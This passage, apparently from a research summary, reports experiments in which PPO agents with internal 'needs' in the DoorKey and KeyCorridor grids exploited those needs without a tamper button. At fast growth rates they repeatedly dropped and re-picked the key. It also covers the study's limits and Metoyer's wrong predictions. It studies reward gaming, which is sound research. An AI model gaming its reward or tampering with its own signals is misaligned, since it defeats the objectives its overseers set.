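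Agents could also exploit the needs without a tamper button. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this, while none did at 1/160. The behavior lowered their overall reward. At a rate of 1/20, agents that did it averaged a total discounted reward of about −0.94 per episode, because their other two needs stayed high. The behavior appeared only when PPO rescaled the advantages, and in KeyCorridor the agents stopped doing it as they learned.

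The experiments cover two small grids and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour. This may matter a lot, because the failed agents' actions stayed nearly random. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1 and still fail the task.
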